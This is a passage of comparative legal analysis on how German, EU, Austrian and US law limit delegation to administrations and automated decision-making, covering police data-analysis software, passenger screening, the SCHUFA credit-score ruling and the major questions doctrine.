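The police had already collected all this data under other laws. German law normally controls later uses through purpose limitation, which allows the police to reuse data for the original purpose or for a sufficiently important new one. The Court thought this was no longer always enough. Judges had developed the principle when officers compared files themselves, and the time this took limited how much they could learn.

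Software removes that limit. It can also produce new information about people, such as a profile of their movements and relationships. The Court therefore treated the analysis as a separate interference with informational self-determination, the right to decide what happens to one's personal data. The interference affects everyone whose data the program processes, including people it never flags.

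Its severity depends mainly on the data the program may use and the methods it may apply. The Court gave examples of both.

| | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Data: source | The police force's own records | Intelligence services, other countries, social networks |
| Data: people | Suspects and their close contacts | Witnesses, victims and bystanders |
| Data: how it gets in | An officer adds files for each search | The platform imports whole databases automatically |
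| Method: search | Starts from a known fact, such as a name | Looks for statistical patterns without a known fact |
| Method: result | A match, or a list of dangerous places | A rating of how dangerous a person is |

The grounds the police need depend on how severe the interference is. For a severe interference, there must be an identifiable danger to a particularly important interest, such as someone's life or the security of the state. Facts must point to a certain type of incident in the foreseeable future and to particular people who may be involved. For a less severe interference, the statute may require either an identifiable danger or a particularly important interest. If the program produces only information that officers could realistically have found by hand, though more slowly, purpose limitation may be enough.

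In the school cases, the legislature could do little about severity, since expulsion is serious however carefully a statute describes it. Here the legislature can either allow a powerful program and require strong grounds for using it, or restrict the program and permit weaker grounds.

The Hesse and Hamburg statutes did not specify which datasets the police software could analyse, and they hardly limited its methods. When asked whether case management data was relevant to preventing serious crime, the Hessian ministry replied that one could never rule it out. It added that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone the police had documented was involved in something. That would include a cyclist who had reported a stolen bicycle.

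The states replied that their police did not do everything the wording allowed, and that the technology could not yet do it. Hamburg's parliament had replaced "data analysis" with "data interpretation" to exclude self-learning algorithms. The Court found this change too unclear and judged severity by what the statutes permitted. The Court of Justice had taken the same approach when it annulled the border guards' powers without asking whether anyone had abused them.

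This rule makes sense especially for software, because a supplier can add a function overnight and the police can switch it on without another vote in parliament. But it can be hard on a careful police force. Hessian officers said they used the precautionary power only where they suspected that someone had already committed a serious crime and would commit similar ones. No statute required this, however, and for certain types of crime they always assumed that more would follow.

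### What parliament must write itself

Parliament may let the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger only if the law makes the interference much less severe. The Federal Constitutional Court divided the work of writing those limits as follows:

1. The legislature fixes the basic limits on data and methods. It must specify which datasets may enter the platform and how far this may happen automatically. It must keep out data from bugged homes and secretly searched computers, and limit how much the program does without a human.
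2. The administration may add organisational and technical detail where it would be impractical for parliament to do so, because such rules are very technical and need frequent updating. It may do this by ordinance or by administrative rules, but either way it needs a statutory basis.
3. The administration must then state its criteria in general form, document them reliably and publish them. The legislature has to impose these duties and decide on the form of publication.

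The English translation obscures the link with the essentiality doctrine. It says that the legislature must provide the "basic legal framework", but the German text, as quoted in an expert statement published by the Bundestag, uses *die wesentlichen Grundlagen*, "the essential foundations".

If each person in the data has links to 20 others, a search for one name leads to 20 people at first, up to 400 if the platform repeats the matching, and up to 8,000 if it repeats it again. The Court held that the statute itself must restrict this automatic repetition, and that it is not enough for the police to configure the platform to prevent it. The administration could then work out the design of the search in more detail.

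Publishing the criteria makes up for a lack of lawsuits. Judges usually clarify vague statutory terms over the years as people challenge decisions. The farmer near Kalkar knew about the reactor and could sue, but people whose data the police have analysed seldom find out. Data protection officers can at least compare published criteria with the files. The Court also required a written explanation in each case of why the police analysed certain datasets to prevent certain crimes.

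These instructions are far more useful to a legislature than a list of factors because they name particular subjects that belong in the statute, much as the judgment on medical students required parliament to list the selection criteria. But they leave a large gap, because the Court did not decide whether parliament must write any limits on data and methods if the statute requires an identifiable danger to a particularly important interest in every case. A state could therefore argue that a strict condition for starting the program lets it leave the program's design to the police.

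### Self-learning systems in police work

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court regarded self-learning systems as potentially very intrusive. An officer's search profile reflects experience with a certain kind of crime. A self-learning system can refine that profile or create a new one, then combine several profiles. It may move further and further from what its programmers wrote, until officials can no longer check how it reached a result. The court cited the European judgment on air passengers in support of this concern. It also feared discrimination, as well as secret access or manipulation by third parties when private companies or foreign states supply the software.

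The Court allowed the police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, which it did not specify. If parliament wants to permit analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must expressly exclude such systems.

The distinction follows from the scale of severity, but it assumes that one can tell a self-learning system from other complex software. The Court saw part of this problem when it noted that a program with fixed rules can also be too complicated for officers and the people affected to follow. It required protective rules for intrusive methods of that kind too.

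The Federal Constitutional Court voided Hamburg's precautionary power at once, which changed little in practice because nobody had used it. Hesse could keep its power until a new law took effect, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, its police could use the power only if they had a well-founded suspicion of a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger people's lives or health or the security of the state. They also had to exclude data from phone surveillance, undercover agents and similarly intrusive sources. According to the court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), these temporary conditions did not determine what the new law had to contain.

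### Screening everyone who flies

The European case concerned the directive on passenger name records, the data that travellers give when they book a flight, including their route, contact details, means of payment and luggage. Airlines must send these records to a passenger information unit, a national office that screens every passenger on flights between the EU and other countries for links to terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

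Air passenger screening starts with a program that compares each booking with databases or with "pre-determined criteria", which are meant to find people the police do not yet know. A hypothetical criterion is a one-way ticket bought in cash a few hours before departure, with a detour through a third country. If the program reports a hit, a staff member reviews it and decides whether to pass it on to the police or another competent authority.

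The Court of Justice (CJEU) found the interference with privacy "undeniably serious" because the system continuously covers everyone who flies, whether or not they are suspected of anything. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the program was wrong about at least five out of six people it identified.

Even a fairly good program can produce a rate like this when almost all passengers are harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million passengers are dangerous and that the program finds 80 of them. If it also flags 4 in every 10,000 of the others, about 400 innocent people are flagged, and five out of six hits are wrong.

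The Court held that these figures did not make the screening unsuitable, because the system had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. But it also held that the system's suitability essentially depended on the human review. The figures partly support this, since the reviewers overruled the program most of the time. In the Banco Popular case, by contrast, no court could point to a change that the Commission had forced on the Single Resolution Board. The figures do not show how many hits the reviewers wrongly confirmed or how many dangerous passengers the program missed. They also combine hits from databases with hits from criteria, so they do not measure how well the criteria worked.

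### What "pre-determined" rules out

The passenger information units set the criteria together with the police and other competent authorities. The Court required the criteria to target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. The units may consider how people prepare for a flight and behave while travelling, and must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour. They may not use criteria that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, even if the criteria are neutrally worded. They must review the criteria regularly, partly to reduce false alarms.

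People may therefore change the criteria, but the CJEU held in paragraph 194 of the judgment that a program may not do so by itself. The word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", which the Court expressly said includes the criteria and their weights. A program that learned from last month's hits to give cash payments twice as much weight would violate this rule unless a person intervened or reviewed the change.

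The next paragraph adds reasons beyond the wording of the directive. If nobody can find out why a program reported a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check, and the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court, in particular by arguing that it was discriminatory. Such technology could therefore violate the right to an effective remedy under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

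Lawyers disagree about how far the ban reaches (Verfassungsblog 2023). The difficult case is a program that developers train on old bookings and then freeze, so that it derives its criteria from data but does not change them while screening passengers. The wording of paragraph 194 probably permits such a program if people review its criteria before it goes into use. The reasoning in paragraph 195 counts against it if the program is too complex for anyone to explain a hit.

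The better reading is that the unit must know its criteria as well as keep them stable. If it had only millions of numerical weights, it could hardly ensure that the criteria are specific or that they include circumstances in a passenger's favour. A fixed program with a short list of intelligible criteria would meet these requirements, even if software had first suggested the criteria.

### What the human reviewer must be able to do

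The CJEU also set conditions for the individual check. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and ensure that the passenger information unit sets objective criteria for judging a hit. Reviewers must look for discrimination as well as error, and the unit must document every review. The unit may not pass on a hit if nothing in the file supports a reasonable suspicion. The police and other authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's result to the program's. They may not base a decision that seriously affects someone solely on the automated result.

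These conditions provide much of what was missing in the Banco Popular case. The reviewer has a standard to apply, leaves a record and can stop the procedure. The Court also required enough staff and equipment, although it set no minimum time for reviewing each hit.

Authorities need not show passengers the criteria during the administrative procedure, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must have access to the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at risk. These rules preserve some secrecy, since smugglers would adapt to a published list, but they make outside criticism harder than the German duty to publish does.

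### Two different safeguards

The German judgment deals mainly with where a rule comes from. It requires Parliament to set the basic limits in a public procedure and the police to publish the general criteria they add. The European judgment deals mainly with who can change a criterion once the program is running. Each judgment only partly addresses the danger that the other covers.

The Court of Justice allows a police unit to screen passenger data using risk criteria that it writes itself, keeps confidential and changes every month. The criteria must be sufficiently specific, people must control them, and judges must be able to examine them. If a German state wanted to search its police data in the same way without an identifiable danger, its statute would have to settle the basic features of the search, and the police would have to publish their general criteria.

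With special safeguards, the German judgment leaves room for a parliament to explicitly authorize a self-learning program that the police may use only when there is an identifiable danger to someone's life. The same program could not screen air passengers under the directive, even with a national parliament's explicit approval.

The European ban is narrower because it rests on the interpretation of one word in one directive. It does not directly apply to a program like hessenDATA. The argument about legal remedies could apply to other software in fields covered by EU law, but the Court has not yet decided how far.

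The two courts also treated the legislature differently. The CJEU kept the directive but narrowed it by interpretation. For example, the directive allowed comparisons with "relevant databases", which the Court limited to databases on people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), member states may not extend the system to all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat.

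EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted that the directive had survived (*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, 2022). The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* asks why the Court upheld the directive while curtailing almost all of its central provisions. The Court reasoned that a law interfering with fundamental rights must itself define the limits, but may use open terms that judges make more specific. Narrowing the directive this way protects passengers sooner than sending it back would have, but it also means that judges wrote limits that, by the German court's reasoning, should come out of a public debate in parliament.

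### New laws and new complaints

Germany's legislatures had the chance to hold that debate after 2023. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation on data analysis. Hesse revised section 25a, but Singelnstein (2024), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, challenged the new version before the Federal Constitutional Court on behalf of six complainants on 21 June 2024. A year later, the Green group in the Hessian parliament asked the state's constitutional court to review the section, in an application by Kalscheuer and Harding (2025), *Normenkontrollantrag*. Bavaria's law also faces a constitutional complaint. In September 2026, Bäuerle reported that complaints against two of the new laws were before the Federal Constitutional Court.

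Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that such laws are unconstitutional because of how they let the police merge data, even before anyone runs a search. The police combine data about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool, and the statutes set neither a threshold for including data nor a time limit for storing it. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, argued in a statement on Hesse's section 25a that even a search an officer starts by hand affects everyone in the merged database, because nobody can sensibly narrow down whose data the software processes.

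The states can partly answer this with the 2023 judgment, in which the Court considered an interference less severe when matching takes seconds and people without a match face no further police action. This reasoning fits a quick comparison better than a pool of data kept for years. In the Europol case, the Court of Justice treated listing a country as harmless because no data had moved yet. Here the data has already moved, so Botta has a stronger case than the European Parliament had.

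Other critics blame the legislatures. Bergemann and Kinz (2026) point out in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that the Court explained at length how to make the interference less severe, above all through the choice of datasets, and they find it hard to understand why parliaments have made so little use of this. An expert statement to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, criticises legislatures for leaving the development of security law to the Court and then copying its limits into their statutes. More detailed judgments make this copying easier. A parliament that copies the Court's limits complies with the essentiality doctrine but may hardly discuss the choices the doctrine reserves for it.

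Members of parliament may also know too little about the software to discuss it. Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that the executive cannot answer to parliament for software without knowing enough about how the authorities use it. EU law may help a little, since police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk under the AI Act, according to Pfeffer (2026) in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*. She adds that the constitutional limits are still unclear in many respects.

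The Federal Government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation GFF (2026) warned that the ministry's draft would permit private software such as Gotham. In August, Rohrbach (2026) objected in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills left important questions about human control, discrimination and legal remedies open. The powers were still being planned on 20 October, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

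Parliament has moved faster on other police and intelligence software. In July 2026 the Bundestag passed a new Federal Police Act that permits live face recognition (taz, *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung*, 2026). By mid-November it had also passed a reform that gives the intelligence services new AI powers. In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue that a sense of urgency was an excuse to drop many established safeguards. They also find it hard to understand why the reform restrains the foreign and domestic services differently, since they think the domestic one needs the stricter control.

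## Fully automated decisions in German and EU law

The programs used by the Hessian police and the passenger information units pick out people for an officer to examine. Software can also issue the final decision, such as a tax assessment, without an official looking at the case. German administrative law permits this mainly where the authority has no discretion. Under EU data protection law, the test is instead how strongly the decision affects a person and whether a human was really involved.

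### Section 35a and its parallels

German authorities began to automate routine mass procedures in the 1960s, but federal law has provided for decisions without human involvement only since 2017. In *Germany*, a chapter on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) trace the change to a reform of tax procedure. Germany has separate procedural codes for taxes, social security and the rest of the administration because the finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping their own. The legislature tries to keep the three codes parallel, so it added a rule on full automation to each.

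As a general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has a margin of assessment when it must judge whether a legal condition is met and the courts review its judgement only in part. Oral examiners are a typical example, since judges check whether the exam was fair but don't re-mark the answers.

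The tax and social security codes use a looser test, and Bavaria has gone its own way for its authorities.

| Rule | What it covers | Is a further legal provision needed? | When a person must be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 35a, Administrative Procedure Act | Administrative decisions in general | Yes | Whenever there is discretion or a margin of assessment |
| Section 155(4), Fiscal Code | Tax assessments and related credits and prepayments | No | When the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it |
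| Section 31a, Social Code Book X | Social security decisions | No | When the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it |
| Article 5(2), Bavarian Digital Act (2022) | Decisions of Bavarian authorities | No | For advice, information and hearings |

In tax law, an official takes over when the taxpayer requests it in a special section of the tax return, the office picks the return for a random check, or a risk management program flags it as unusual. The program's criteria are confidential, so taxpayers cannot know why it did or did not flag their return.

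The other two codes have no such list. If an authority uses automation, they require it to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the program would miss. For example, under section 31a, a housing allowance office could let a program calculate ordinary claims, but if a tenant writes that she has just lost her job, an official should read her letter.

### Registering a car and putting tables on the pavement

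Car registration is one of the few fully automated procedures that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found in practice, along with notices for the public broadcasting fee. The Road Traffic Act and an ordinance on vehicle registration provide its legal basis. An owner applies online, and the program checks, among other things, her identity, whether the car is insured and whether its roadworthiness test is still valid. If the legal conditions are met, she is entitled to the registration. The office may not refuse on other grounds, such as thinking the town has too many cars, so officials have no discretion. If the program wrongly rejects her insurance, a judge can check the same facts and correct the result.

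A café owner who wants to put four tables on the pavement needs a permit for a special use of the street, and the authority has discretion. It has to weigh the owner's business against pedestrians' need for space and the neighbours' need for sleep. It could refuse, allow only two tables or require the owner to clear them away by ten in the evening. A program may check the form, measure the pavement on a map and draft the permit, but section 35a requires an official to decide, even if the pavement is eight metres wide and nobody objects.

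The city might try to avoid this by adopting an internal rule to approve up to four tables wherever two metres remain free. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regard such self-imposed rules as a borderline case. They think automation may also be lawful if the circumstances leave only one lawful outcome. The internal rule makes the result predictable, but an authority with discretion must still consider unusual cases. If the pavement leads to a school for blind children, for example, a program that measures only the pavement's width will not take that into account.

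### Is discretion the right dividing line?

Section 35a is easy to apply. Courts review discretionary decisions less closely, so lawyers already need to know whether a statute grants discretion. The wording often makes this clear by saying that an authority "may" or "must" grant a permit. The rule also leaves the weighing of interests to people and limits full automation to decisions that a court can review completely.

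Requiring a legal provision stops an office from automating its decisions without telling anyone. In German usage, a "legal provision" can be an ordinance as well as a statute, so a ministry may choose the suitable procedures if an enabling law permits it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer are therefore only partly right that the requirement's purpose is to leave this choice to the legislature alone.

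But the rule forbids some harmless automation. Suppose an authority can choose whether to let people pay a 30-euro fee a month late. A program could grant every request without hurting anyone, but it may not issue the decision, because the authority has discretion.

Section 35a also fails to protect people from grave decisions made under fixed rules. When a German driver reaches eight points for traffic offences, the authority must withdraw the licence. A lorry driver may lose his job as a result, but because the authority has no discretion, section 35a would let the legislature automate the withdrawal. Under the essentiality doctrine, the severity of the effect would count most, but section 35a does not mention severity.

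A decision can be difficult even when the authority has no discretion. A statute may require an authority to refuse a permit if a "prevailing public interest" stands in the way. If courts review that question fully, the authority has no margin of assessment, but applying the phrase may still take a great deal of judgement. Some scholars therefore read section 35a as covering only simple decisions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in the provision's history.

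The most serious gap is that section 35a does not apply when software only advises and an official formally takes the decision. German law generally sets few barriers to such software, and authorities use it far more than full automation. Since 2017, for instance, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has analysed refugees' speech to help determine where they come from. Officials may simply accept what a program recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. If they do, nobody actually exercises the discretion that section 35a reserves for people.

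Breaking the rule also has limited consequences. Scholars generally consider an automated decision made without the necessary legal provision unlawful but not void, and a court may disregard the error if it did not affect the result. A decision in which a program exercised discretion is more open to challenge and may be void. Section 35a serves only as a warning to the legislature, which can depart from it in any later statute because the Administrative Procedure Act does not rank above other statutes.

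### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public authorities. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

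A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable measures to protect the people affected. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 requires at least that people can get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to an Austrian government bill, point out that it is unclear whether an authorising law must offer all three.

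Article 22 covers much of what section 35a misses. Withdrawing a driving licence has legal effects, so a law that automated it would need safeguards even though the authority has no discretion. But the word "solely" seemed to create the same gap for software that only advises. If a human signature were enough to avoid Article 22, an authority could have an official approve the software's recommendations without reviewing them.

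### A credit score as a decision

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness. It uses statistical methods to predict, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan, and gives the result as a score to banks, landlords and other clients.

A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company explained its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

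The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to conclude a contract. Otherwise nobody might have to explain a refusal properly, because the bank had not calculated the score and SCHUFA had not made the lending decision. Treating the score as a decision placed the duties on SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated. The Court left the German court to examine whether national law on credit scoring provided a valid exception.

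In the Banco Popular litigation, the same Court treated only the Commission's endorsement as a binding decision, and the plan behind it as preparation. The two results can be partly reconciled, because in both cases the Court chose the solution it thought would give people an effective remedy. They differ because the credit applicant needed information that only the body preparing the decision had.

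The Court's approach makes the rule less certain. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who objects that the Court replaced a factual question, whether a human took part, with the harder question of how much influence that human had. The answer is easy if a bank rejects everyone below a certain score. It is harder if the bank also considers income and employment and still lends to a third of applicants with low scores. The Court set no percentage threshold, and a rejected customer cannot see the bank's other files to check how often it lends despite a low score. SCHUFA's duties also depend on how its clients use its scores, since the same score may count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another.

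This criticism is fair, but a purely formal test would be worse because, though easy to apply, it would be almost as easy to avoid. Evidence of how often employees depart from the score can also reduce uncertainty about the score's influence.

The reasoning in the SCHUFA case fits public authorities well, although the case did not concern one. If officials almost always follow a program's recommendation to refuse a benefit, the recommendation may be an automated decision under Article 22. German procedural law would still treat the refusal as the official's own decision. The authority could then comply with section 35a but still break EU law, unless a statute with suitable safeguards authorised the practice.

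In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would make automation easier to justify, but would not by itself change when a score counts as a decision.

### Austria leaves the choice to ordinances

In 2026, Austria chose a different model from section 35a. Its general law on administrative procedure had required a human to approve every written decision, even when a computer produced thousands. On 23 September, the lower chamber of parliament voted to change this, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The upper chamber followed on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The opposition parties voted against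 the bill. It was to take effect once the law gazette published it.

Under the new section 18a, the highest authority in a field, such as a minister, determines by ordinance which matters a program may decide. If it has not, the authority that handles the cases may issue the ordinance itself. According to Parlament Österreich's notes, a matter must be suitable for automation given its facts, its legal questions and the state of the art. Mass procedures that the law largely determines normally qualify. Matters involving discretion can also qualify, as long as the authority can settle in advance how to use it. An Austrian city could therefore probably automate the café permit if it had a rule detailed enough to cover the relevant cases.

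Critics opposed the choice by ordinance from the start. In *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*, a statement on the first draft for the digital rights organisation epicenter.works, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) objected that this moved a central decision from parliament to the administration without adequate limits. They wanted the statute itself to exclude sensitive fields such as asylum. They also cited the Netherlands, where an automated system for detecting benefit fraud had led to false accusations against about 26,000 families. The organisation complained that the later bill still contained no such exclusions. In parliament, a Green member made the same point about who decides, and a member of the right-wing FPÖ called the bill a blank authorisation to be used later.

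The government's side can answer that an ordinance is public and that parliament would struggle to list every suitable procedure. Even epicenter.works' *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, an open letter against the bill, accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow fixed rules. But the bill itself could have included those limits. Its reference to the state of the art resembles the formula in the Kalkar case, but there better technology raised the level of protection that authorities had to demand, while in Austria it mainly increases the number of decisions that authorities may fully automate.

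The Austrian rules are stricter about how the software works. The authority must keep a "determining influence" on every decision, an idea that goes back to Austrian Constitutional Court judgments of the 1980s on computer-generated decisions. According to Parlament Österreich's notes, an official's approval is usually enough for a program with fixed rules, because its results are known in advance. Before using machine learning, the authority must understand the system and its training data well enough to predict its results. The statute also requires a documented test phase, regular checks and a way to stop the process. Self-learning systems are usually ruled out, according to the notes, and any update needs new approval and another test phase.

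Kneidinger and Lohninger had criticised the draft for treating fixed-rule programs and machine learning alike. The explanatory notes distinguish the two, but such notes do not bind an authority as a statute does. The Austrian bar association ÖRAK wanted a human to bear final responsibility, but the draft attributed decisions only to "the authority".

According to the notes, a decision drafted by software stays outside section 18a if an official has comprehensively reviewed the draft and then confirmed it. If the official signs without reading, one could therefore argue that the decision is fully automated and needs an ordinance. Section 35a contains no comparable requirement for the official's review.

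The notes are less convincing about chatbots that advise people on their applications. Citing SCHUFA, they conclude that such advice is not an automated decision because it binds neither side. But SCHUFA's score did not bind the bank either. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she has no claim, she may never apply, and then no official will see her case.

Anyone who receives a fully automated decision may object within two weeks without giving reasons. The decision then lapses, and a human must decide the case again. This is a stronger right than having a human glance over the old result, but a tenant who was granted 200 euros and believes she is owed 260 loses the basis for the 200 until an official has decided. Commenting on the first draft, Kneidinger and Lohninger warned that people might give up their right to object for fear of a longer wait.

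Once the time for objections has passed, the authority may still cancel or change an automated decision within two months of issuing it, without having to show that the decision was unlawful. The government wanted this emergency power in case a programming error affected thousands of people at once. The authority must protect acquired rights as far as possible when using it. The first draft offered a choice between six months for unlawful decisions only and three months without that condition. The final period is shorter than either, but a person who has already spent money granted by the decision still bears part of the risk of errors in the authority's software.

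## The European tests side by side, and against the American ones

The essentiality doctrine, the Meroni doctrine and Article 290 TFEU all limit delegation, but they bind different bodies and apply for different reasons.

| | Essentiality doctrine | Meroni doctrine | Article 290 TFEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is limited | The German federal and state parliaments | EU institutions that empower an agency | The EU legislature, and the Commission when it uses the power |
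| What triggers the limit | The decision is essential, mainly because it interferes severely with a fundamental right | The agency would get a wide discretion to make policy | The rule involves a political choice or a serious interference with fundamental rights |
| What may still be delegated | Details, if the statute sets the content, purpose and extent | Defined powers that courts can review, and wider ones if an institution endorses the result | Non-essential elements, if the law sets the objectives, content, scope and duration |
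| Who checks | The Constitutional Court, after a complaint or a referral | The EU courts | The EU courts, and Parliament and the Council if they reserved a right to object or revoke |
| What follows from a breach | The Court voids the provision or sets a deadline for a new one | Annulment | Annulment, sometimes with the rules left in force until new ones replace them |

Of the two EU rules, Article 290 is closer to the German test because a serious interference with rights is enough to make a matter essential.

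A breach usually delays the legislature more than it restricts what the legislature can enact. After the rulings on the Climate Act and the sea borders decision, the old rules stayed in force for a while, and the legislature could still adopt much of their content by the proper procedure.

### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives Congress "all legislative Powers" that it grants, and the Supreme Court formally forbids Congress to delegate any of them, a rule stricter in wording than the European ones. *Nondelegation Nonrevolution* (Dopplinger, 2025) explains that the Court doesn't regard a power to make rules as legislative if Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Congress has met this standard by telling agencies to regulate in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates.

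The US Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much, both in 1935. One of them let the President approve "codes of fair competition", including one that fixed working hours and a minimum wage in the live poultry trade. The Court held that Congress may not transfer its "essential legislative functions", but according to Schütze it never worked out which functions those are. American law therefore also uses the idea of what is "essential", but has almost no case law defining it.

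Critics of broad delegation hoped for a stricter test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund, paid for by telecom companies, that subsidises communications services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter, the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company contributes that share of its own expected revenue. In early 2022 the share was 25.2 per cent.

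Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, called the contributions a tax and argued that Congress had to fix a rate or a maximum. Six of the nine justices disagreed. The statute requires "sufficient" contributions, which they read as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may raise what the programmes need and no more. This limits the FCC only because Congress also specified who benefits and which services qualify. The services must be affordable, widely used and essential to education, health or safety. The majority added that requiring a number would guarantee little, since it would allow a statute with an absurdly high cap but rule out a tightly worded one that gave no figure. The German judges had likewise allowed parliament to set criteria for emissions after 2030 instead of exact amounts.

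Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and courts and the public must be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law. Wider powers require more guidance. For example, Congress can give an agency far less instruction for defining "country elevators", a kind of grain store, than for making rules that affect the whole economy. *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means*, a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, predicts that if the Court ever strengthens the test, it will probably do so by enforcing this requirement of proportionality.

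The case also resembles *Meroni*, in which the European Court annulled decisions about a levy that private bodies had calculated. A private company owned by an association of telecom companies prepares the FCC's cost and revenue projections. The FCC announces the resulting share, which counts as approved unless the FCC revises it within 14 days. The American judges accepted this arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can correct its figures. The FCC therefore has more direct control than the Commission had over the plan for Banco Popular, which the Commission could only endorse or send back to the Board with objections.

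### The major questions doctrine

Someone who cannot show that Congress delegated too much power may still argue that it never delegated the power at all. The major questions doctrine helps with this second argument because it requires the executive to point to "clear congressional authorization", rather than a vague or general clause, for any extraordinary power it claims.

The term "major questions doctrine" first appeared in a Supreme Court opinion in 2019, in a dissent by Justice Gorsuch, according to Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine*. The Court adopted the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. A statutory clause let the Environmental Protection Agency determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency had relied on it to make the electricity industry shift away from coal. The Court held that the clause did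 not clearly give the agency that much power. In 2023 the Court used similar reasoning to stop the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

The doctrine proved more divisive in the tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 law on economic emergencies lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the rate for most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. On 20 February 2026, six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts gave four main reasons for demanding a clear authorisation:

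- The President claimed a power without limits on amount, duration or scope.
- No president had used this law for tariffs in almost fifty years.
- The economic and political stakes were enormous. The government itself cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by 4 trillion dollars.
- The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, which normally delegates tariffs in explicit terms and with strict limits, such as a 15 per cent cap for 150 days.

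Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his opinion. The separate opinions show how little the justices agree about the doctrine (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly when it gives away a major power. Barrett thinks it describes how a reasonable reader understands a statute in context, so less obvious clues can be enough. Justice Kagan, joined by two others, reached the same result without the doctrine. She combined the law's nine verbs with its eleven objects to get 99 permitted actions, and found that, apart from the disputed one, none raised revenue. The three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to tariffs, partly because tariffs concern foreign affairs.

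Four opinions embrace the major questions doctrine in different ways, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the administrative lawyer Levin finds nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that Roberts would have decided differently without the doctrine. Levin expects it to survive but to matter less.

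Unlike the European tests, the major questions doctrine is satisfied if Congress states clearly that the President may impose any tariff on any country. The German parliament cannot delegate an essential decision, however clearly it says so. In practice the American rule may still be harder to satisfy, because a German government can usually get its majority to amend a statute. Dopplinger notes that legislation faces many more obstacles in the United States, and that political polarisation often leaves old statutes unchanged.

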